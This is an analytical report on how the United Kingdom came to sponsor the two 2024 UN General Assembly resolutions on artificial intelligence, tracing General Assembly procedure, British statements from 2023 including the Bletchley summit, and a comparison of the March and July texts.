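# The United Kingdom and the two UN General Assembly resolutions on artificial intelligence of 2024

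## How the General Assembly adopts resolutions, and the UK's position on AI before 2024

In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly, in which each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote, adopted its first two general resolutions on civilian artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom sponsored both. No state asked for a vote on either, so the evidence for the UK's position is its sponsorship and what its ministers and diplomats said.

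The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which passed on 21 March as Resolution 78/265 (the March resolution). China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which passed on 1 July as Resolution 78/311 (the July resolution). Capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI.

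Neither resolution binds any state. The UN Charter gives the Assembly the power to discuss and to recommend, and only Security Council resolutions can be legally binding, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), a practical guide from the Swiss mission to the UN, adds an exception for decisions on what members pay towards the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets. The March resolution contains goals and principles but no rules, process for drafting a treaty or proposal for an international governing body, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal note from the American Society of International Law.

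Governments still argue over the wording of such texts because negotiators treat phrases from earlier resolutions as "agreed language", which they fall back on when they cannot settle on anything new. Ruder and colleagues point out that language from a resolution passed by consensus carries more weight than language from one that went to a vote. A sentence about AI that the UK accepted in 2024 may therefore reappear in later negotiations.

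### From draft to adoption

One state usually writes the first version of a resolution and becomes its main sponsor. Many drafts go first to one of the Assembly's six Main Committees, but both AI drafts went straight to the plenary, the full Assembly, where states normally negotiate a text before it is submitted. The main sponsor invites other delegations to meetings that UN diplomats call "informal informals", and circulates successive versions with square brackets to mark who proposed what. Once delegations seem to have reached a deal, the text can go into a "silence procedure", in which they consult their capitals and the text counts as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline.

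The main sponsor then tables (formally submits) the draft. The UN Secretariat translates it into the six official languages and issues it under a document number containing an "L" (A/78/L.49 for the March text and A/78/L.86 for the July one).

This order of events makes a government's views hard to reconstruct. Governments argue over wording in informal informals, which are not technically meetings of the Assembly and leave no meeting records, so the official documents omit this stage. If the UK pressed for changes to either text, it did so in those sessions.

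Other states can join the main sponsor of a draft resolution, at its invitation, through an online portal. Under the United Nations' *Guidelines for Submission of Draft Proposals in the General Assembly* (2017), states that sign up before submission are original sponsors, named on the draft when it first appears, and those that sign up later are additional sponsors. An official reads out the additional sponsors' names before the adoption. The list stays open until then, so a delegation can join from its desk in the hall. The published resolution doesn't name the sponsors, so they have to be looked up in the draft and the meeting record.

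The UK is one of the 55 original sponsors listed on the front page of the UN General Assembly's draft of the March resolution. The General Assembly's record of the July draft lists 28 original sponsors, but includes the UK only in the longer list of additional sponsors.

Early and late sponsors formally support the same text, so it is probably a mistake to read much into the difference between them. A state may join late because the main sponsor did not invite it earlier, its capital was slow to approve, or it was still bargaining. The list of sponsors shows the order in which states joined but not their reasons.

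Sponsoring a resolution is a political commitment. It creates no legal or financial obligation, and the resolution itself imposes no legal duty. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to decision-making in the Assembly, states, "To co-sponsor a resolution is to give it strong support." Because a government that merely tolerates a text can choose not to sponsor it, sponsorship is the strongest evidence of the UK's position on each of the two resolutions as a whole. It is much weaker evidence of the UK's position on any single paragraph, because a state cannot sponsor only part of a resolution.

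### What adoption without a vote leaves open

The General Assembly adopts a draft resolution without a vote unless at least one member requests a vote. It adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions this way, by the United Nations' estimate, and did so with both AI resolutions because no member requested a vote on either.

A decision is made by consensus when no state insists on a vote, whereas unanimity requires every state present to vote the same way. Some governments don't insist because they have no strong view. Others have considerable objections but, as the United Nations describes it, go along because the great majority wants the text, even though they would find it hard to vote in favour. A delegation may also avoid a vote to protect concessions it has won in the negotiations, since it can lose them if the majority is sure of winning and no longer needs to compromise. Adoption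 without a vote therefore shows that every member could accept the text, but not which members were enthusiastic and which were reluctant.

A state that wants to record its reluctance can give an explanation of position, a short speech before or after the adoption in which it says how it interprets the text or which parts it has doubts about. Diplomats use these speeches to join a consensus without appearing to accept every line.

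According to Ruder and colleagues, the main sponsor and co-sponsors of a resolution cannot give explanations of position. The UK formally gave up this usual place for reservations when it sponsored the two drafts, though sponsors can still speak in the debate on the agenda item or issue a statement outside the hall. The lack of a British explanation of position is therefore poor evidence that the UK had no doubts about the wording.

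### The Security Council meeting of July 2023

The formal record of 2024 is so thin that the UK's statements from 2023 matter more than they otherwise would. They all come from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which left office in 2024. In March 2023 that government published a white paper with five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and fairness, and it wanted to rely mainly on existing regulation in each sector. Its first major step on AI abroad was at the UN.

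The UK held the monthly rotating presidency of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security, in July 2023. It used the presidency to call the Council's first formal meeting on AI, which Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired on 18 July. Guterres (2023) thanked the UK for convening the meeting in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also briefed the Council.

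The headline of PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) made the plan sound much bigger than what the British deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, described in the interview. He wanted "a serious discussion" of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how "inclusive international cooperation" could promote its safe and responsible use. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, expected no formal outcome in its forecast *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

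The UK set out its thinking in a concept note, the background paper that a presidency circulates before a meeting. Woodward (2023), the British ambassador, circulated it in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*. The note lists possible benefits such as monitoring ceasefires in real time, clearing mines more accurately and forecasting where refugees will move. For development, it lists faster drug discovery, better weather prediction for countries adapting to climate change, and personalised teaching. It also introduces "AI frontier risks", which range from biosecurity, cyberattacks and disinformation to the design of weapons of mass destruction. One guiding question for Council members was how to promote the safe development of AI while seizing the opportunities for sustainable development.

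In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly set out four principles for AI, which were that it should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. "Open" meant supporting freedom and democracy, and "responsible" meant being consistent with the rule of law and human rights. He called for urgent work on the global governance of AI "because AI knows no borders". He did not propose that the UN should do the governing, and he did not take up Guterres's earlier suggestion of a UN watchdog for AI. He said the UK would build on existing initiatives, some within the UN (UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the AI for Good summit in Geneva) and some outside it (the G20, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD). He then announced that the UK would hold a global summit on AI safety that autumn.

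### Dowden at the General Assembly

Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden spoke for the UK at the General Assembly on 22 September 2023, early in the annual session that later adopted both AI resolutions. *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (Dowden, 2023) was mostly about AI, and much of that was about frontier AI, the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. He said the main dangers would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives", meaning people using the systems to do harm, accidents, and systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend. He responded to those who thought this was science fiction by quoting the statement by hundreds of AI researchers and developers that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

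He argued that guardrails for AI had to develop in parallel with the technology, whereas governments had usually regulated new technologies after the fact. "Global regulation is falling behind current advances," he told the Assembly. He did not want to slow AI down, and said he did not believe anyone could "hold back the tide".

He praised the leading companies for their voluntary safety commitments but said that tech companies "must not mark their own homework". He thought only states could give the public assurance on the gravest national security risks. Britain's contribution was its Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team building the capacity for external red-teaming, in which outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. He hoped it would become a permanent institution "with an international offer" and thought it important that liberal democracies build this kind of capacity.

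Dowden presented poorer countries as beneficiaries of AI. He said it could raise crop yields, detect pandemics and save energy, and he called it a "democratising tool" that could empower millions of people, much as digital technology had already spread across the developing world. But he proposed no computing power, training or money for countries that lack them, and he treated wide access as something the technology could bring about more or less by itself. This differs from the idea of capacity-building, which assumes that countries need support to gain access.

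He said the UK would work "with like-minded allies in the United Nations" and through the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD. He also conceded that governments might not yet know where the risks lay, or "even the fora in which we must determine them".

### The Bletchley summit

The government had in practice already picked its forum for frontier AI safety. On 1 and 2 November 2023 it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

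The declaration's strongest statements are about risk. Its signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, from the most capable models, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the developers of those models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also planned to build shared scientific evidence about the risks and develop national policies suited to them.

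The signatories also address development, though in softer terms. They mention "bridging the digital divide" and "welcome" approaches that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", but commit to nothing specific. Britain, China and the United States all signed, so the UK had already endorsed the idea of supporting AI capacity-building eight months before the July resolution, which China drafted.

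On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments and AI companies agreed on a plan for testing frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants, but not China or any of the African and Latin American countries that had agreed to the declaration the day before. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records concern that developing countries may lack the technology needed to build AI and yet be heavily affected by it. It also mentions a new aid programme for AI in Africa that Britain launched with partners.

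The UN had a recognised but not central role at the summit. The declaration refers repeatedly to "existing international fora" and names the UN only in connection with its Sustainable Development Goals. In the Chair's Summary, participants welcomed the potential role of Guterres's new AI Advisory Body and UNESCO's ethics recommendation, alongside the work of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the Council of Europe. Work on frontier safety was to continue at further summits, a virtual one co-hosted by South Korea within six months and one in France after a year. A week later, ministers told Parliament that the summit had established the UK as "a global leader on AI safety". Their statement, published as UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), did not mention the UN.

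None of this was hostile to the UN, and no minister said in 2023 that the General Assembly was the wrong place for AI. Dowden came closest to explaining why the UK also worked on AI outside the UN. He told the Assembly that technology companies often had "country-sized influence" in AI, and that the challenge therefore required "a new form of multilateralism". Companies took part in the Bletchley summit, whereas only member states can vote in the General Assembly.

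## The US-led resolution of March 2024: the UK as an original sponsor

The United States started negotiating a resolution on AI in the General Assembly within weeks of the Bletchley summit. The White House said the talks lasted nearly four months, and Besheer (2024), in *At UN, Nations Cooperate Toward Safe, Trustworthy AI Systems*, reported more than three, so they probably began in late November or December 2023.

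The resolution grew out of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which told the US government to "lead efforts to establish a strong international framework" for AI. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from that order, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*. American officials confirmed in Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024) that the resolution mirrored the order. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had turned to the General Assembly "to have a truly global conversation".

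American officials said that more than 120 countries gave feedback and that the negotiators considered thousands of suggested edits (The National, *UN adopts milestone resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). When reporters asked whether Russia or China had opposed the text, the officials acknowledged "lots of heated conversations", but The National gives no details. None of the press coverage identifies an edit that Britain asked for.

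### The sponsors

The UN issued the draft on 11 March 2024 with 55 original sponsors, including the UK. The list also included Brazil, Kenya, Morocco, Singapore, South Africa and every other G7 member, so the UK's early signature didn't set it apart from its closest allies. Some secondary accounts, such as IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, wrongly give the draft's date as the date of adoption. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March.

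The number of sponsors had passed 60 by 14 March and reached about 97 by 20 March, the day before the resolution was adopted. China was not an original sponsor but had joined by then, Defense One reported. American officials said they had incorporated feedback from China, which may help explain why it joined, though neither government publicly linked the two in that week's coverage. Russia never became a sponsor.

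The UN General Assembly's library record lists 71 additional sponsors. Three of them (Djibouti, North Macedonia and Sierra Leone) were already named as sponsors on the draft, so the total is 123 sponsors, including the United States.

### The safety provisions

The March resolution applies only to AI "in the non-military domain", so it leaves out autonomous weapons and other military uses. The United States was gathering support for a separate political declaration on those. The resolution covers the whole life of a civilian system, from "pre-design" to decommissioning.

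The UN General Assembly defines safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving, responsible, oriented towards sustainable development, and fully respectful of human rights and international law. It does not define "safe" separately. "Reliable" is the closest item on the list to what an engineer would mean by "safe", and most of the others concern how a system treats people and whom it benefits.

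The preamble lists the risks of designing or using AI improperly or maliciously. AI could hold back the Sustainable Development Goals, widen digital divides, reinforce inequality and bias, lead to discrimination, undermine the integrity of information and weaken human rights, including privacy. The list ends with the risk of accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors".

Paragraph 5 is the closest the resolution comes to a prohibition. In it, the Assembly calls on states and, where applicable, others to "refrain from or cease the use of" any AI system that nobody could run without breaching international human rights law, or that puts human rights at undue risk. The resolution does not name any such systems or appoint anyone to identify them, so each government judges its own systems.

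Most of the practical safety measures are in the 17 items of paragraph 6:

- Item 6(b) concerns measures to identify, evaluate, test for and reduce risks while developers are building a system and before anyone deploys it.
- Item 6(c) concerns ways for users and third parties to report technical vulnerabilities, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents" after a system's development, testing and deployment.
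- Items 6(e) and 6(f) concern monitoring and managing risks, and investing in safeguards, including physical security and the security of the AI systems themselves.
- Item 6(g) concerns watermarks, labels and other tools that show where digital content came from.
- Item 6(n) concerns sharing information about best practices, benefits and risks among the organisations that build, supply and use AI, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems".

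The Assembly only "encourages" states to do these things, "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. It also expects them to keep "their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". The UK government wanted to regulate AI mainly through its existing sectoral regulators, and nothing in paragraph 6 would have required it to change that approach.

### The development provisions

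The operative paragraphs, which set out the Assembly's actions, begin with development. In paragraph 1, the Assembly "resolves to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". In paragraph 2, it resolves to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. It adds that this standard must "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and fair access to the benefits, particularly for developing countries. This wording seems intended to keep safety requirements from becoming a barrier for countries that can't afford to meet them.

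In paragraph 4, the Assembly calls on states to "cooperate with and provide assistance to developing countries", including through better digital infrastructure, affordable technology, more research funding and help with using data and computing power. Item 4(f) has the most urgent wording, on "urgently mobilizing means of implementation", including technical assistance and financing. "Means of implementation" is the UN's term for the money, technology and skills needed to carry out a goal.

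The Assembly attaches no sums, deadlines or named donors to any of this. It also qualifies the transfer of technology with the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that owns a technology would hand it over only under an agreement it accepts. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Assembly just before the adoption that her government understood the phrase to mean "a voluntary basis". The UK gave no interpretation of its own at that meeting. A reasonable guess is that it read the phrase the same way, since it had a similar interest in protecting its companies' technology.

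Even with those limits, the resolution's wording on development goes further than the UK had in 2023. Neither Dowden's speech to the Assembly nor the Bletchley Declaration promised poorer countries anything specific. Six months after the speech, the UK sponsored a call for states to provide assistance and urgently mobilise financing.

### Frontier safety

The resolution contains much less about what had worried the UK most in 2023. The table compares the concerns that British ministers and the Bletchley signatories had raised with the nearest wording in the resolution.

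| Concern in 2023 | Nearest wording in the March resolution |
| --- | --- |
| Testing models before release | 6(b), on testing before deployment, for AI systems in general and with no role for an outside tester |
| People misusing AI to do harm | "Malicious actors" in the preamble; reporting of misuse in 6(c) |
| Accidents | "Accidents" in the preamble; incident reporting in 6(c) |
| Systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend | None |
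| Loss of human control over AI | None; 6(k) encourages human oversight, such as the review of automated decisions that affect people |
| Catastrophic harm or extinction | None |
| Cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special danger | None; 6(f) mentions the security of AI systems themselves |
| Frontier AI | "Advanced artificial intelligence systems", once, in 6(n) |
| Special responsibility of frontier developers | None; paragraph 9 encourages companies in general to obey the law and follow UN principles on business and human rights |
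| Further work through the Bletchley summits | None |

The resolution mentions two of the dangers Dowden had named to the Assembly, misuse and accidents, but not a third, misalignment. It doesn't mention Bletchley or use the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "frontier".

Thomas-Greenfield named the Bletchley Declaration first when she listed the international initiatives on which the US draft built. The preamble, however, mentions only UN bodies and initiatives, among them UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and Guterres's advisory body. In the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly states that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The UK accepted this wording while continuing its own series of summits outside the UN.

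The omission of catastrophic risk doesn't seem to come from American indifference. Vice-President Kamala Harris mentioned "catastrophic risks to all of humanity", among other risks, in her statement welcoming the adoption. The idea was also acceptable to China, Brazil and India, which had all agreed to a warning about it at Bletchley.

The subject of the resolution probably explains more. The United States submitted it under an agenda item on UN conferences "in the economic, social and related fields", and its title is about seizing opportunities for sustainable development. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges", but the examples she gave were deepfakes in elections, biased algorithms and disruption to jobs. Getting 193 states to agree on extreme risks may also have been harder than getting agreement among the 28 that had come to Bletchley.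 We don't know whether the UK asked for stronger wording. It already had another forum for frontier safety, so it could sponsor a resolution about other things without giving up that agenda.

### The joint statement of 14 March

Three days after the UN issued the draft, Thomas-Greenfield read a joint statement to reporters in New York on behalf of the European Union and 54 states, including the UK and the United States. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published it as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). It is the main statement that the UK joined that month.

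The statement's order is striking for a government that had spent the previous autumn warning about frontier AI. It begins with AI's "enormous potential" for economies and societies and the need to spread the benefits to countries "at all levels of development". It then lists problems that AI could help to solve (poverty, health, food security, climate, energy and education) and promises to bridge the AI divide through capacity-building and digital literacy. Human rights and international law appear only in the third paragraph, at the end of a list of qualities that AI systems should have.

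Safety appears only in the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and, less directly, in words such as "reliable" and "responsible". The word "risk" does not occur, although the draft resolution itself contains a long list of risks.

This is weak evidence of British priorities, because the United States drafted the statement. Its first sentence puts the United States ahead of the "co-sponsors who join me", and the United Nations' *Linda Thomas-Greenfield (USA) on the resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has the same opening in its verbatim text. The statement was also an appeal for support that ended by urging all member states to join the "more than 60 co-sponsors", and the benefits of AI were a better argument to put to undecided developing countries than the dangers of frontier models.

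States could choose whether to have Thomas-Greenfield speak on their behalf. Eleven of the original sponsors, including Brazil and South Africa, are not among the states she spoke for, while ten states that were not original sponsors, including India and Poland, are. The UK was an original sponsor and was also one of the states she spoke for. On its behalf she said "we are resolved to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides", a more direct commitment to that goal than Dowden had made in September.

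### Adoption on 21 March

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote at the end of the following week. According to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), Thomas-Greenfield introduced the draft, an official read out the additional sponsors, and the president of the Assembly asked whether members wished to adopt it. No other state spoke on the item, so the record contains no British speech.

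Mexico tried to give an explanation of position after the Assembly had moved on to another resolution. The president refused, saying Mexico had asked for the floor too late. The Mexican delegate disputed this, but the record does not include her country's views on the text.

Lederer (2024) reported in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* that ambassadors from the UK, the Bahamas, Japan, Morocco, the Netherlands and Singapore joined Thomas-Greenfield at a news conference afterwards. A longer Associated Press report describes them as "enthusiastically" supporting the resolution, but quotes only Thomas-Greenfield. UN Web TV has a 22-minute video of the event, *Joint stakeout by US, Bahamas, Japan, Netherlands, Morocco, Singapore and UK*, without a transcript. Of more than a hundred sponsors, the UK was one of only six to appear alongside the United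 States, which suggests that it was a more active supporter than most.

No separate written comment from that week by a British minister or the UK's mission to the UN has been found. Japan's mission published one, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki, Permanent Representative of Japan* (Yamazaki, 2024), which describes Japan as one of the first co-sponsors and mentions its work on advanced AI through the G7's Hiroshima process. A British statement could have mentioned Bletchley in the same way. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, from December 2024, Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance, including the resolution.

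### The objection that the resolution requires nothing

Critics doubted that the resolution would change much because it imposes no duties. Alper (2024), in *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence*, called it the latest in a series of government initiatives, "few of which carry teeth". The text also sets no deadlines for states and creates no body to check what they do.

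China, for example, sponsored the resolution, which has a strong paragraph on human rights, even though its own 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content such as "inciting subversion of state power". Many human rights lawyers would regard that as a restriction on free expression. China could sponsor the resolution because it remained the judge of its own compliance.

In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*, civil society groups made a narrower complaint about development, objecting that the paragraphs on closing the digital divide called for "stronger partnerships" when further commitments, including on funding, were urgent. This slightly understates the resolution, since item 4(f) mentions financing. But no government promised any money in the resolution, and the groups were right that it lacked details on implementation.

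The sponsors replied that agreement on principles had to come first. In a White House statement, Sullivan called the resolution "a baseline set of principles to guide next steps". Thomas-Greenfield told the Associated Press that it was "just the first step", though an important one. Yamazaki expected it to contribute to the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that states planned to conclude that September.

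On this view, the resolution compels nobody, and its value lies in what comes later. That is plausible, because UN negotiators often reuse agreed language and 123 sponsors gave this wording unusually broad support. But that support was easier to win because the text required so little, and a baseline is useful only if later negotiators build on it. They had a chance to do so within months, when China brought its own draft to the Assembly.

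## The China-led resolution of July 2024: the UK as an additional sponsor

The UN issued China's draft on 25 June 2024, three months after the General Assembly adopted the American text. The draft's front page names 28 original sponsors, not including the UK. On 1 July, just before the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, an official read out the states that had become sponsors since the draft was issued. They included the UK, the United States, France, Germany and Japan. The transcript, in the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2024), contains no British speech on the item.

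### The sponsors

Nearly all of the 28 original sponsors were developing countries. They included Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, and none belonged to the G7 or the EU. Only four (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) had also been original sponsors of the March resolution.

The UN General Assembly's library record lists 117 additional sponsors. Two of them, Equatorial Guinea and Gabon, were already on the draft, so the total is 143, or 20 more than in March. All seven G7 members joined during those six days, as did every EU member except Lithuania. Russia, which had not sponsored the March text, also joined. Of the March resolution's 55 original sponsors, 51 also sponsored the July one. The UK's late signature is therefore weak evidence about the UK in particular, because nearly all its G7 and EU allies signed in the same week.

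The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July has the same wording as the draft of 25 June, so the UK can't have delayed signing until it won a change to the text. The public record doesn't show why it signed late.

China's representative told the Assembly that his delegation had held four rounds of consultations on the text, but his account does not show which states asked for what. According to a later analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a "Group of Friends" of some eighty countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia, tabled the resolution. The draft names 28 states but does not mention the group.

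The adoption attracted little attention in the hall. According to *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, the United Nations' press summary of the day's meetings, the Assembly spent most of its time debating how to protect populations from atrocities. It took up the AI text between resolutions creating a World Fair Play Day and a World Kiswahili Language Day. Before the fair play resolution was adopted, Russia complained about the treatment of its athletes. The summary reports only China speaking on the AI text.

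### Capacity-building in the July text

The July resolution is narrower than the March one and mostly concerns help for developing countries. In paragraph 1, the Assembly repeats its March pledge to bridge the AI divide and promises more capacity-building through "North-South, South-South and triangular cooperation". In UN usage, these terms mean help from richer countries to poorer ones, exchanges among developing countries, and such exchanges supported by a donor or international organisation.

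Paragraph 5 has the most practical detail. The Assembly encourages states, "in particular developed countries", to do more through training, technical assistance, exchanges on policy, joint research and centres for AI capacity-building. It also mentions technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", the same qualification as in March. In paragraph 11 it encourages developing countries to use the help that the UN and other organisations offer, including help with writing national AI strategies.

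The word "voluntary" occurs three times, in connection with cooperative initiatives, joint research laboratories and frameworks for cooperation. It avoids implying that donors and owners of technology have a duty to share, so it probably came from richer countries, though we don't know who proposed it.

Unlike the March text, the resolution creates one piece of follow-up work. In paragraph 15, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report to its eightieth session, due to open in September 2025, on the challenges that developing countries face in AI capacity-building, with recommendations. He must do this "within existing resources, processes and documents", so the UK, one of the larger contributors to the UN budget, was not agreeing to extra spending.

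### What China took from the March resolution and what it left out

The table compares the two texts on the points that matter most for the UK's position. The numbers refer to paragraphs that set out the Assembly's actions.

| Subject | March resolution | July resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Nine qualities, including respect for privacy | Six of the nine, without privacy |
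| Human rights | General duty of respect, and a call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law (5) | General duty of respect only (2, 3) |
| Testing and risk management | Testing before deployment, incident reporting, monitoring and safeguards (6(b), (c), (e), (f)) | No specific measures; "minimizing its risks" as a general aim (1) |
| Military AI | Outside the scope | Outside the scope, with a longer disclaimer |
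| Intellectual property | Safeguards, including for copyright-protected content (6(i)) | A mention in the preamble |
| Open-source AI | Research into benefits and risks (6(o)) | Benefits and risks in the preamble; encouragement to consider both when expanding its use (7) |
| Finance | A call on states to mobilise financing urgently (4(f)) | Encouragement to increase financing (2) |
| The UN's role | A unique contribution to global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (13) | A central role in development cooperation (12) |
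| Follow-up report | None | From the Secretary-General (15) |

China's drafters plainly worked from the American resolution adopted in March. They reaffirmed it by number and title in the preamble and used its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" throughout. Their passages on linguistic diversity in training data, algorithmic bias, fair competition and the role developing countries should play in AI governance all have close counterparts in the March resolution.

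The omissions mostly concern safety. The July text does not contain the word "privacy", which was part of the March text's definition and appeared several more times there. In March the Assembly recognised that badly designed or malicious AI systems "pose risks", and it listed them. In July it recognised that such systems "could pose potential risks and challenges", but gave no list. The July text also does not mention accidents, watermarks, advanced models or the catastrophic risks that British ministers had talked about in 2023.

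The UK's sponsorship of the July resolution can reasonably be defended. The resolution is about capacity-building, and the Assembly had agreed on a long list of safety measures only three months earlier. The July text reaffirmed the March resolution and left all of those measures in place, so the UK gave up nothing formally by sponsoring it. But negotiators can now quote from two UK-sponsored descriptions of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, only one of which includes privacy.

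The wording on development finance is weaker than in the American-led resolution of March. The March resolution "calls upon" states to assist developing countries, including by "urgently mobilizing" finance. The July resolution only "encourages" them to provide more, although it singles out developed countries in its call for more cooperation. For a donor government such as the UK, it was therefore no more demanding on money than the resolution the UK had already sponsored.

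The Assembly is more favourable towards open-source AI (systems whose components others can freely use and modify). It notes the benefits of open models and open data for spreading AI more widely. But it also mentions their "potential risks", and twice adds "among other methods and business models", which leaves room for companies that sell access to closed systems.

### Paragraph 6 and American investment rules

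In paragraph 6, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. (Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, quotes it as "free, open", which makes it sound more like a demand for free trade.)

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, gave this bland-looking paragraph a political meaning when he met reporters on the day of the adoption. On 21 June the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," Fu said, as quoted in ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He said China did not think such measures fostered an inclusive business environment, and that the proposed rule would divide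 the world over AI standards and rules. Arab News' *China says US targeting of AI not helpful to healthy development* (2024) led with this criticism rather than with the resolution.

Almost the same wording appears in paragraph 9 of the March resolution, where the Assembly "recognizes the need for increased collaboration" to bring about such an environment. The UK had therefore sponsored the phrase before China drafted its own resolution. China moved it from the middle of a long paragraph into a separate one and turned it into a direct call. American officials said in March that they had taken in Chinese feedback, so China may have suggested the phrase originally, but that is a guess.

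Britain has its own interest here, since its National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block foreign takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI. It could still sponsor paragraph 6 without contradicting itself, because the Assembly does not define "non-discriminatory", the paragraph is not binding, and a government can argue that a restriction based on national security does not discriminate. The United States presumably reasoned this way, since it sponsored the paragraph ten days after proposing the investment rule.

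A sentence in the preamble may have a similar purpose. In it, the Assembly notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and global cooperation. Governments under sanctions often describe sanctions this way. According to the United Nations summary, Nicaragua, an original sponsor, condemned "unilateral coercive measures" the same day in the debate on atrocities. But the AI resolution names no specific measure or country, so a state that regards its own sanctions as lawful can also accept the sentence.

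### The UN's "central and coordinating role"

Fu also claimed a larger role for the UN than the resolution does. He told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, as "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". In paragraph 12, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in "international development cooperation", but the paragraph does not mention AI.

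Governments were arguing about this distinction in 2024. Guterres's advisory body on AI had argued in its interim report for a central UN role in governing the technology. At a briefing for member states on 25 March, it proposed several new entities, including a scientific panel that would report every six months. The Biden administration responded with a paper that "douses" the UN's ambitions, according to the headline in Devex, an international development news outlet.

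The July resolution doesn't settle how central the UN should be in governing AI. The Assembly "looks forward" to the advisory body's final report without endorsing its proposals. It also wants developing countries to take part in "international processes and forums" on AI governance, which could include bodies outside the UN. This was compatible with the British approach of 2023, in which the UN was one venue among several and the government held its own summits on frontier AI. Sponsorship would have marked a real shift in British policy if paragraph 12 had given the UN a central role in governing AI, but the paragraph only supported its role in coordinating development work.

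The resolution does not use the word "sovereignty", although the Carnegie Endowment describes it as linking AI and sustainable development with national sovereignty. Its closest language is the repeated condition that help should fit developing countries' "national needs, policies and priorities", a phrase that also appears in the March resolution.

### Three days before a general election

The Assembly adopted the resolution on Monday 1 July, three days before the UK general election. Pre-election restrictions on government activity had applied since 25 May, according to the Government Communication Service's *General Election guidance* (2024), and the UN issued the draft a month after they began.

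The pre-election restrictions did not prevent the UK from sponsoring a resolution. Under the Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* (2024), "international business will continue as normal", although ministers were to be careful about new initiatives and commitments. Officials standing in for a minister at an important international meeting were to negotiate and vote according to a position that the lead minister had cleared. The guidance gives a resolution as an example of the decisions this covers, but does not mention sponsorship.

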